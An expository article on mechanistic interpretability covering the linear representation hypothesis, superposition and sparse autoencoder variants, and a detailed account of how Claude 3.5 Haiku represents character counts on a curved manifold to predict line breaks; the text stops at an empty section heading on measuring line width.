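# Do linear features fully describe how a transformer works? Line-break representations and the limits of sparse autoencoders

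## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its output. Much of their work on large language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each property of a text, such as being in French or mentioning a surname, as a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Researchers call these properties features. To find the directions, they mostly use sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Published lists grew from thousands of directions in 2023 to millions by 2024.

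It is unclear how much of a model's working such a list explains. The most detailed study of a single case, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line, and it is not obvious that a running count should have a direction.

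### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every possible next token. In between, it works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding table assigns each token a starting vector, a stack of layers changes that vector step by step, and a final matrix turns the result into the scores. The vector a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

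The residual stream is the running vector at each token. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers take their input from the stream and return their output to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and rotate the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. The individual entries therefore have no special significance, and any meaning in the stream lies in directions.

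Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the calculation inside each head splits into two independent halves:

- The QK part (for "query" and "key") decides where a head looks. It scores the current token against itself and each earlier token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
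- The OV part (for "output" and "value") decides what the head copies. A matrix picks out some portion of the other token's residual stream and adds a transformed version of it to the current token's.

If a head at token t gives weight aₜₛ to token s, and M is the head's OV matrix, the head adds the sum of aₜₛMxₛ over all s to the residual stream at t. Heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads in the same model can use quite separate parts of the stream.

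The second part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

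Neurons would be convenient units of explanation, and researchers tried them first, but most turn out to be a poor choice. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons also have to pass their results through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

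### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis says that an activation x has the form

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

up to a constant offset. Each d is a fixed vector of length one, the direction of one feature. Each z is a number, zero or greater, that gives the strength of that feature on the present token. Of the n strengths only a few are above zero at any one time. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) credits the idea to research on word vectors from 2013 onwards, where adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gave roughly "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made it the common starting point for work on language models. They were careful about what the word "linear" covers. Only the step from the strengths to the activation is linear, while the strengths themselves may depend on the text in as complicated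 a way as one likes.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that had used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. They found that these papers use it for different things, mostly as a working assumption to justify a method. Three claims in particular should be separated because they require different evidence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a variable from a model's activations by taking a weighted sum of their entries. Researchers train it on examples with known answers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, but the model may not have a feature for it. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A probe for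 "red" works perfectly because it only has to add up the red neurons, even though nothing in the network stands for redness. A probe for "black circle or white triangle" would work just as well. *Beyond Decodability* reports something similar for vision models trained from scratch. Probes could often read the parts of an image from the models' activations, but the representation was not a sum of those parts, and the models failed on new combinations.

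A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99%.

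A much stronger claim is that every feature is a single direction. One clear exception would refute it, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including the days of the week, which some models place around a circle. Two probes, one for each coordinate of the circle, can still recover the day, though no single direction represents it. Hardly any finding, by contrast, could count against the weaker claim that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims of this kind have a definite meaning only once someone specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. That seems right, and it means that a result from the last layer of one model is weak evidence about the middle layers of another.

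For reverse-engineering, the most important claim is that the active directions and their interactions explain the output. Bricken and colleagues broke this claim into conditions. Researchers should be able to say when each feature is active and how changing it affects later layers, and the two accounts should agree. The features should also account for a significant portion of what the layer does, which researchers can test by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Even if a list of directions closely rebuilds every activation, it may not show how the next layer combines them. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

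### Features with several dimensions

In 2024 *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, challenged the claim that every feature is one direction. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 formulation, responded in a note that Adam Jermyn edited for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah concedes that the original definition mixed up the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second idea much deeper and keeps the word "linear" for it.

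On this wider reading a feature may fill several dimensions so long as it meets two requirements. Composition is addition: when two features are present together, the activation contains the sum of their contributions. Intensity is scaling: a stronger presence of the same feature multiplies its contribution by a larger number. The formula becomes

x = z₁m₁(θ₁) + z₂m₂(θ₂) + …

where θ is the value that the feature takes (which day of the week, for instance) and m(θ) is the point for that value on a curve or surface, the feature manifold. If m does not depend on θ, it is a fixed direction and the earlier formula returns. For a circle of weekdays, moving round the circle changes the day, and moving straight out from the zero point makes the same day more strongly present. Each value thus has its own ray from zero, and along that ray everything works as it does for a one-dimensional feature.

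The requirement about scaling rules out many shapes. If a curve passed through two points on the same ray, it would use the same direction for two different values, and the second value would be indistinguishable from the first at a higher intensity. Olah's note also considers, without adopting it, a further requirement that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. This is harder to satisfy on a manifold because neighbouring points are nearly parallel.

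Olah allows that one could describe a manifold as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features rather than as a single feature. The argument for treating it as a single object is that it is continuous, so the points between familiar values can also have meaning. For example, a model might place "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. An explanation that lists a model's directions can always cover such a curve, but the list may need to be very long, and it doesn't show which directions are neighbours.

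Researchers do not yet agree on what the linear representation hypothesis covers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as sums of points on several manifolds, with the linear representation hypothesis as the special case in which every manifold is a ray. This description keeps the requirement that features add but drops the general requirement that they scale. A circle of weekdays falls outside the hypothesis under this definition, but can satisfy Olah's. The difference in definitions explains some of the disagreement over whether the hypothesis is false, but by no means all of it, because whether one direction per concept is enough to describe a model is a question of fact.

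### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If a model has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Storing more features than dimensions in nearly perpendicular directions is called superposition.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with their unit directions 120 degrees apart. We read a feature off an activation by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction (the sum of the products of matching entries). The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5.

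| Strengths of the three features | Readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, at strength 1, the other two have readings of −0.5. The ReLU sets these false readings to zero, so all three strengths are recovered exactly. When two features have strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. When all three have strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

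The arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. Suppose that each of the three features is present on one token in twenty, independently of the others. Then about 95% of the tokens that have any of them have just one, and the scheme stores three features in two dimensions with an error on only the remaining 5%. If each feature were present on half the tokens, errors would be too common for the scheme to be useful. The hypothesis therefore requires that few strengths are above zero at once.

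In the case of two active features, the activation still contains enough information to recover their strengths. Among all combinations of non-negative strengths that give the same activation, only the correct one uses fewer than three features. A search for the sparsest combination would therefore find strengths of exactly 1 and 1, where the dot product and ReLU give 0.5 and 0.5. Compressed sensing, the field of mathematics that studies such recovery, has theorems on when it succeeds. A neural network, however, is limited to something much closer to the dot product and ReLU.

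*Toy Models of Superposition* showed in 2022 that networks can learn arrangements of this kind through ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were usually present, it represented the two most important features in a dimension each and left out the other three. When all five were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, it represented them all, arranged as a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. In 2026, researchers still dispute whether superposition is the right account of language models.

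Neurons with several unrelated meanings do not prove that a model represents features as overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron marks one context and the model guesses evenly among the tokens for the other three, the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions, which training reduces) is about 0.8. If the neuron marks two contexts, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though a single neuron has no overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models with single-meaning neurons by forcing activity to be sparse during training, but they abandoned that approach for this reason and turned to analysing models after training.

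### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained on a large collection of activations from a finished model to find directions that would make the formula of the linear representation hypothesis hold. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and work by Bricken and colleagues popularized the method within weeks of each other. For one activation x, it works as follows.

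1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a constant vector b. This gives one number for each entry of the dictionary, the learned list of directions, which is usually much longer than x.
2. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. What remains is the list of strengths, z = ReLU(Ex + b).
3. The decoder adds up the dictionary's directions in proportion to those strengths and adds a constant vector c. The result is the rebuilt activation, x̂ = Dz + c, where the columns of the matrix D are the directions.
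4. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small over many activations. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Training has to hold the directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, it could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

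Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, using eight billion activations as data and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. They chose a simple encoder partly because it takes little compute and partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The simple encoder can get feature strengths wrong, as the triangle example shows. If an autoencoder has the three correct directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with no constants, and receives an activation with two features at strength 1, it computes a strength of 0.5 for each. The rebuilt activation points in the right direction but has half the correct length.

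The training loss does not measure whether a sparse autoencoder's features are meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely long dictionary has a direction for every possible activation. This dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, but it reveals no structure. Researchers have to check separately whether a sparse autoencoder feature corresponds to a feature that the model uses, and Bricken and colleagues reported that they had found no satisfactory single measure of success.

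Most of the 2024 variants change how the autoencoder keeps z sparse. The loss above uses an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, called L0, but this count changes in whole-number jumps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 penalty has a slope, but it biases the strengths downward. If an activation consists of a single feature at strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the feature's strength by λ/2, however strong the feature is. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) still lists this shrinkage as the main defect of the L1 version.

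TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty. They keep the k largest numbers from the encoder, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders rebuild activations better than the L1 version at equal sparsity, and trained one with 16 million directions on GPT-4. One drawback is that k is the same for every token, however simple or complex the text. Many directions also stop being active altogether, a problem larger autoencoders share in general. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary go dead without countermeasures, but only 7% of their largest one when they used them. The method is still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), for instance, applies it to the reasoning of language models.

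JumpReLU autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), give each feature its own threshold. Suppose the encoder's value for a feature is about 1 when the feature is present and sometimes 0.2 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU can suppress the false 0.2 only by subtracting 0.2 from everything, which also reduces the real value to about 0.8. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 outputs 0 when the feature is absent and about 1 when it is present. The loss penalises the number of active features directly. This count provides no useful slope for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated one from the cases very close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as faithful as those from TopK autoencoders, and often slightly more so.

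A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that aims to capture computation across layers. It has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it stands in for the calculation rather than only describing one activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one is the earlier feature's strength on the current token times a virtual weight, which is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. The virtual weight depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, whereas a connection between ordinary sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP has to be recalculated for each text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840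 features each on the Qwen-3 models.

The crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) computes one set of feature strengths from several layers and uses it to rebuild all of those layers, with a separate direction for each feature at each layer. A feature that persists through ten layers therefore appears once in the dictionary instead of ten times. Lindsey and colleagues found that such a feature's direction often changes considerably from layer to layer, even where the feature stays strong. A cross-layer transcoder combines the crosscoder and transcoder designs. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

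## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents position in a line

Lines in source code, emails, court rulings and scanned articles often break before they exceed a fixed number of characters. Language models trained on such text learn to predict newline tokens in the right places, and even very small models can do this given enough earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues chose this task because it is common in training text and because a researcher can wrap any passage to any width and know the correct answer. They expected a model's mechanisms to be clearer for tasks it does often and well.

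The main example is a sentence wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only 8 are left, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a second version of the prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model should continue on the same line.

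A person can see that the line is nearly full, but the model receives only token numbers, which do not directly indicate how many characters each token has. The prompt does not state the limit of 50 either. Each earlier newline only narrows down the limit, because the words before the newline fitted and the next word did not. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so that line shows only that the limit is between 49 and 52.

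Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed the newlines, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. It would make some errors even if it counted perfectly, because it may predict a different next word from the one in the text.

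### What a linear probe finds

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. In the example, it is 42 at "called". Gurnee and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the count from the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, as the numbering starts at 0). The probe reached an R² of 0.985, which means its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters.

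The probe measures the activations along one direction and ignores how they move in all the others. It therefore does not establish that the model represents the character count simply by moving the activations further along one direction as the line fills up. Similarly, height on a spiral staircase is an exact linear measure of how far someone has climbed, even though the steps go round in a circle.

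A probe can score well even when no direction varies linearly with the count. Suppose one coordinate of the activation follows half a sine wave, from trough to peak, as the count goes from its lowest to its highest value. The best linear prediction of the count from that coordinate has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The closeness to Haiku's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that a representation can be substantially curved and still give a very high R².

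Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They consider representations in which each coordinate is a wave and the slowest waves are the largest. A linear probe can add these waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series builds a function from sines and cosines. For a one-dimensional quantity, such as a date, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coordinates the probe can use. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this rate for historical years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

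### Ten features and a curve

The sparse features gave the first sign that the count has more than one dimension. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features. On the word "called" in the example, two of its features seemed to respond to position in the line. One was active at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. The researchers then averaged the strength of every feature at each count and looked for features that rose and fell smoothly as the count changed. They found ten, which together cover the whole range. For most counts, two of the ten are active.

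The features have wider ranges further along the line, so they locate a token less precisely near the end of a long line than near its start. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to number perception in animals, which also becomes less precise for larger numbers. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

Crosscoders of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first feature, which then determines the rest. The set of ten still depends partly on how they selected it. They also found three features that cover counts of roughly 20 to 45 but respond to different lines. One is active at every line width, another mostly in wide text, and the third mostly near the end of the line.

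To see the representation without going through the crosscoder, Gurnee and colleagues took all tokens with a given count and averaged their residual streams at layer 2. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular words and topics. They then applied principal component analysis to the resulting 150 vectors, one per count. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas one would have captured almost all of it if the vectors lay along a line.

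Within these six dimensions, the averages form a continuous curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result closely followed the same curve, with slight kinks near the directions of the individual features. Ten directions can approximate 150 points because two or three features are active at any count, and their strengths change gradually as the count changes. The count can therefore be described by the strengths of ten features or by the nearest point on the curve, and the two descriptions largely agree.

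The 95% figure applies to the averages, and single tokens are much more scattered. Gurnee and colleagues measured the scatter with 150 logistic probes, one for each character count, which together give a probability for every possible count. After layer 1, the probes' typical error was 5 characters. In the example, " aluminum." exceeds the limit by only 2 characters, so an estimate this rough would often be wrong in such close cases. The estimate becomes more precise over the following layers as more attention heads contribute.

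### The curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the measurements on seven open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters, trained a linear probe at each layer, and analysed the averages at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance of the averages in three components |
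|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

These models also have the curve, but it is usually simpler than Haiku's, with most of the variance in three components, and it is clearest at a later layer. GPT-2 has the least orderly curve and also rarely breaks lines correctly. The largest version of GPT-2 predicted only 20% of the newlines, against 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so training data seems to matter more than model size. In Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, T-Tech also found sparse autoencoder features that are each active over a limited range of counts, with peaks spread across the whole line. All of these results are correlational, as T-Tech says of its probes.

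Related curves appear in a task without line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct several random strings of equal length, so the model could predict where the next one should end. The position within the current string and the length of the earlier strings lay on two similar curves, aligned so that each position matched the length with the same value.

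### Why a single line is not enough

Suppose a model stored the count along one direction, with a distance δ between neighbouring counts. It could reliably distinguish 41 from 42 only if δ were larger than the noise in the activations. Count 150 would then lie 150 times as far from zero as count 1. The model would have to either handle vectors of very different lengths or reduce δ and confuse neighbouring counts.

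Normalisation makes the problem worse. Before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, a transformer rescales the vector to a standard length, so mainly its direction matters. Even an infinitely long straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, which gives 150 counts an average of at most 1.2 degrees each. The angles between neighbouring counts also shrink towards both ends of the line. If the line runs through the origin, all the counts on one side have the same direction and differ only in length.

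The opposite solution would be to give each count its own dimension, perpendicular to all the others. This makes the counts easy to tell apart, but it uses 150 dimensions of the residual stream for one small task. It also handles imprecise estimates poorly. When an estimate can't distinguish 41 from 42, it helps if the two counts have similar vectors, but perpendicular vectors have no similarity.

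A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. All its points can be at about the same distance from zero, neighbouring counts have similar vectors, and distant counts have clearly different ones. Attention heads can also compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve onto another, which has no equivalent on a straight line.

### Why the curve ripples

In Haiku, neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As the distance between two counts grows, the similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and found it in the average activations, the weights of the logistic probes and the directions of the ten features. They explain it as a result of fitting a sharply curved arrangement into too few dimensions.

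Their explanation starts with 150 points arranged in a circle, which avoids complications at the ends of the range. Ideally, each point would have a vector similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. This is possible in 150 dimensions. Let X(s) be the desired similarity between two points that are s steps apart. As it depends only on the distance, it is a sum of cosine waves:

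X(s) = w₀ + w₁cos(2πs/150) + w₂cos(4πs/150) + …

The weights w measure how strongly each frequency is present. The waves are the eigenvectors of the table of similarities, and the weights are proportional to its eigenvalues. The lower-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. The constant takes up one dimension and every other frequency takes up two, for its sine and cosine, so five dimensions hold the constant and the two lowest nonzero frequencies.

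A similarity with a narrow peak needs many frequencies, and with only a few of them it cannot stay flat outside the peak. If the peak is very narrow, all the frequencies have nearly equal eigenvalues, and the similarity in five dimensions is close to

(1 + 2cos(2πs/150) + 2cos(4πs/150)) / 5.

| Steps between two points | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
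| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.2 |

The central peak is much wider than intended, and the similarity falls to −0.25 before rising to 0.2. The same curve has visible ripples when viewed in three dimensions. In return, the points are well separated. The whole curve is about 509 degrees long, measured as an angle at the origin, so neighbouring points are 3.4 degrees apart, nearly three times the average for a straight line.

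Haiku's curve is close to this construction. A given number of Fourier waves accounts for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition account for the most variance possible. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the ranges widen along the line, while the Fourier construction treats all counts alike.

They also simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions to check whether ripples arise when points settle into place gradually. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side, a number chosen to match the error of the probes, and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings of alternating similarity. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the ripples stronger. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape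 that other researchers had found in representations of colours, dates and years.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the simulation's forces by hand, so it supports the explanation only if training exerts similar forces. In both Haiku and the Fourier construction, a single linear map can also move the point for each count along the curve to the point for a slightly higher count. The heads that detect the end of a line depend on this, but the simulation's rippled curves generally allow no such map.

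Karkada and colleagues explain ripples differently, by the statistics of text. How often two months or two years occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that word embeddings trained on such data have waves as their coordinates. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance in time, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²), where σ is larger when the falloff is slower. The slow waves form the overall loop and the fast ones form the ripples. On this account, the shape comes from the data, without any pressure to save dimensions. They also want to explain the counting curve, but their proofs concern words. The model has to compute a character count, so the proofs do not directly apply to it.

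The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the shape alone because they share the same mathematics. Whenever the similarity between items depends only on the distance between them, principal component analysis produces waves, whatever the reason for the similarity. The waves also tend to fit the range of values that the researcher sampled. T-Tech found that the helix in three of its models made one full turn about every 155 characters, nearly the same as the 150-character lines in its data. A study of shorter lines might well have found a tighter helix in the same models. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn of a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers often use principal component analysis to look for simple patterns in brain recordings. A neat curve in a plot of principal components is therefore weak evidence that a model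 uses the curve.

### Testing whether the model uses the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the activations in two ways. First, they ablated the count subspace at one early layer, setting to zero the part of the activation that lies in the leading principal components of the count, and measured the loss on the next token. For comparison, they did the same with a random subspace of equal size. Removing the count subspace greatly increased the loss where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere.

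The ablation shows that the model needs something in this subspace to predict newlines, and for little else, but it does not show that this is the character count. Because of superposition, a small subspace can contain parts of many unrelated features, which the ablation would also remove. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it less serious here because the count is present on nearly every token, which makes it less suited to superposition. The ablation also does not show the shape of the representation, because deleting the whole subspace would do the same damage if the counts were arranged in it quite differently.

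The second test changed the count to a chosen value. On the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average over all tokens in the dataset with count c. They did this at three adjacent early layers on "called", and made a matching change on "also", the word before it, so that the two counts stayed consistent. If the model uses the count as expected, it should write " aluminum." when c is at most 40, since 40 + 10 = 50, and break the line when c is higher. The substitution did change whether the model broke the line, and it was enough to make the change within the six dimensions of the count subspace.

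The substitution is stronger evidence than the ablation because it changes the model's behaviour in a predictable direction rather than just damaging it. It shows that later layers read the count from these six dimensions, at least on this prompt. It is less informative about the curve, because all the substituted values were averages that lie on the curve, and the test doesn't show what the model would do with an activation off it. The averages may also include information besides the count, such as line width, since a count of 120, for example, only occurs in text at least that wide.

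Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The model's line breaks were on average 13.5 characters from the correct place for widths of up to 300 characters. Removing the three leading components of the count at layer 5 made this error much larger at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. The count subspace is therefore necessary for line breaking in a second model.

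Todd and colleagues then tested whether bringing the curve closer to an ideal helix would improve the model. In the original Llama, an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation among individual tokens. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on line breaks in the ordinary way, which reduced its error to 4.6 characters. They trained another copy only to bring its counts closer to the helix, without any feedback on its predictions. The helix then accounted for 93% of the variation, and the error fell to 7.3 characters.

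However, copying the improved helix coordinates from either version into the original model barely reduced the error, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The training must therefore have improved something besides the position of each token on the helix. It may have improved the estimate of the line width, since the original model made its largest errors when it had only a few earlier lines to infer the width from. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or the activations of later layers, recovered much of the improvement.

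## How the model decides to break the line

To break a line in the right place, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to add up token lengths, subtract the total from the line width, and compare the difference with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, to find the order of these steps. They then examined the attention heads that carry out each step.

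### Counting characters with attention

The embedding table already holds information about token length. When Gurnee and colleagues grouped embeddings by length, from 1 to 14 characters, the groups lay roughly around a circle with an extra wave in a third dimension. Layer 0 also has features for short, medium and long words. Their ranges overlap, and some common tokens activate none of them.

The weights of an attention head sum to one, so the head averages token lengths instead of adding them. A line of five four-character tokens has the same average token length as a line of ten, although the second line is twice as long. To produce a total, the head needs a signal that depends on the number of tokens in the line.

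The last newline can supply this signal. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that puts all its weight on the newline by default and copies nothing from it. Each later token in the line takes a fixed share of the weight, say 2%, and the newline keeps the rest. The head copies a vector from each of these tokens, always in the same direction, with a length proportional to the token's character count. The length of the output is then always 2% of the total character count. For example, after tokens of 3, 5 and 4 characters, it is 0.02 × (3 + 5 + 4) = 0.24. This head counts exactly, but it runs out of weight after 50 tokens, and its output only moves along a straight line as the count grows.

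The real heads are rougher, and each covers a different part of the line. A head keeps its attention weight on the newline for the first s tokens, then spreads it over up to r recent tokens, where s and r vary from head to head. An average token has about four characters, so full weight on the newline corresponds to an estimate of about 4s characters. Once the newline has no weight left, the line must have at least s + r tokens, and the estimate becomes 4(s + r). The head then corrects the estimate depending on whether the tokens it attends to are shorter or longer than average.

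One head in layer 0, L0H1, keeps its weight on the newline for about four tokens and then spreads it over the previous four to eight. Its output depends on where the weight is:

- With all its weight on the newline, it strengthens the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and weakens those for 30 to 80. The line has at most about three tokens at this point, so it is unlikely to be longer than 30 characters.
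- With no weight on the newline, it defaults to a count of 40, which corresponds to about eight tokens of five characters, including spaces.
- If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it strengthens the directions for 10 to 35 and weakens those above 40. Tokens of five or more characters have the opposite effect.
- With some weight on the newline and some on other tokens, it produces a mixture of these outputs.

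L0H1 puts no weight on the newline at either 60 or 120 characters into a line, so it can barely distinguish the two positions. Heads with later offsets have to cover that range.

Dividing the work among several heads also produces the curve. Each head in layer 0 writes almost along a single direction. Suppose one head's output grows from zero to its full size over the first 20 characters and then stays constant, while a second head's output grows between 20 and 40. Their sum moves along the first head's direction, turns at 20, and continues along the second's. With more heads and overlapping ranges, the corners become a smooth bend. A single head could not easily produce the curve because it can only average its inputs and multiply the result by a fixed matrix, which adds no curvature.

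The summed output of five layer 0 heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93, and the summed output of eleven heads from the first two layers reaches 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters. The layer 1 heads do better because they use the rough count from layer 0 as well as the token lengths. Each layer 1 head's output is already curved.

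Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this account because attention affected the count four times as much, so the account covers most of the counting but not all of it. Other models may spread the counting over more layers, since the count is clearest at a later layer in the models that T-Tech tested.

### Measuring the line width

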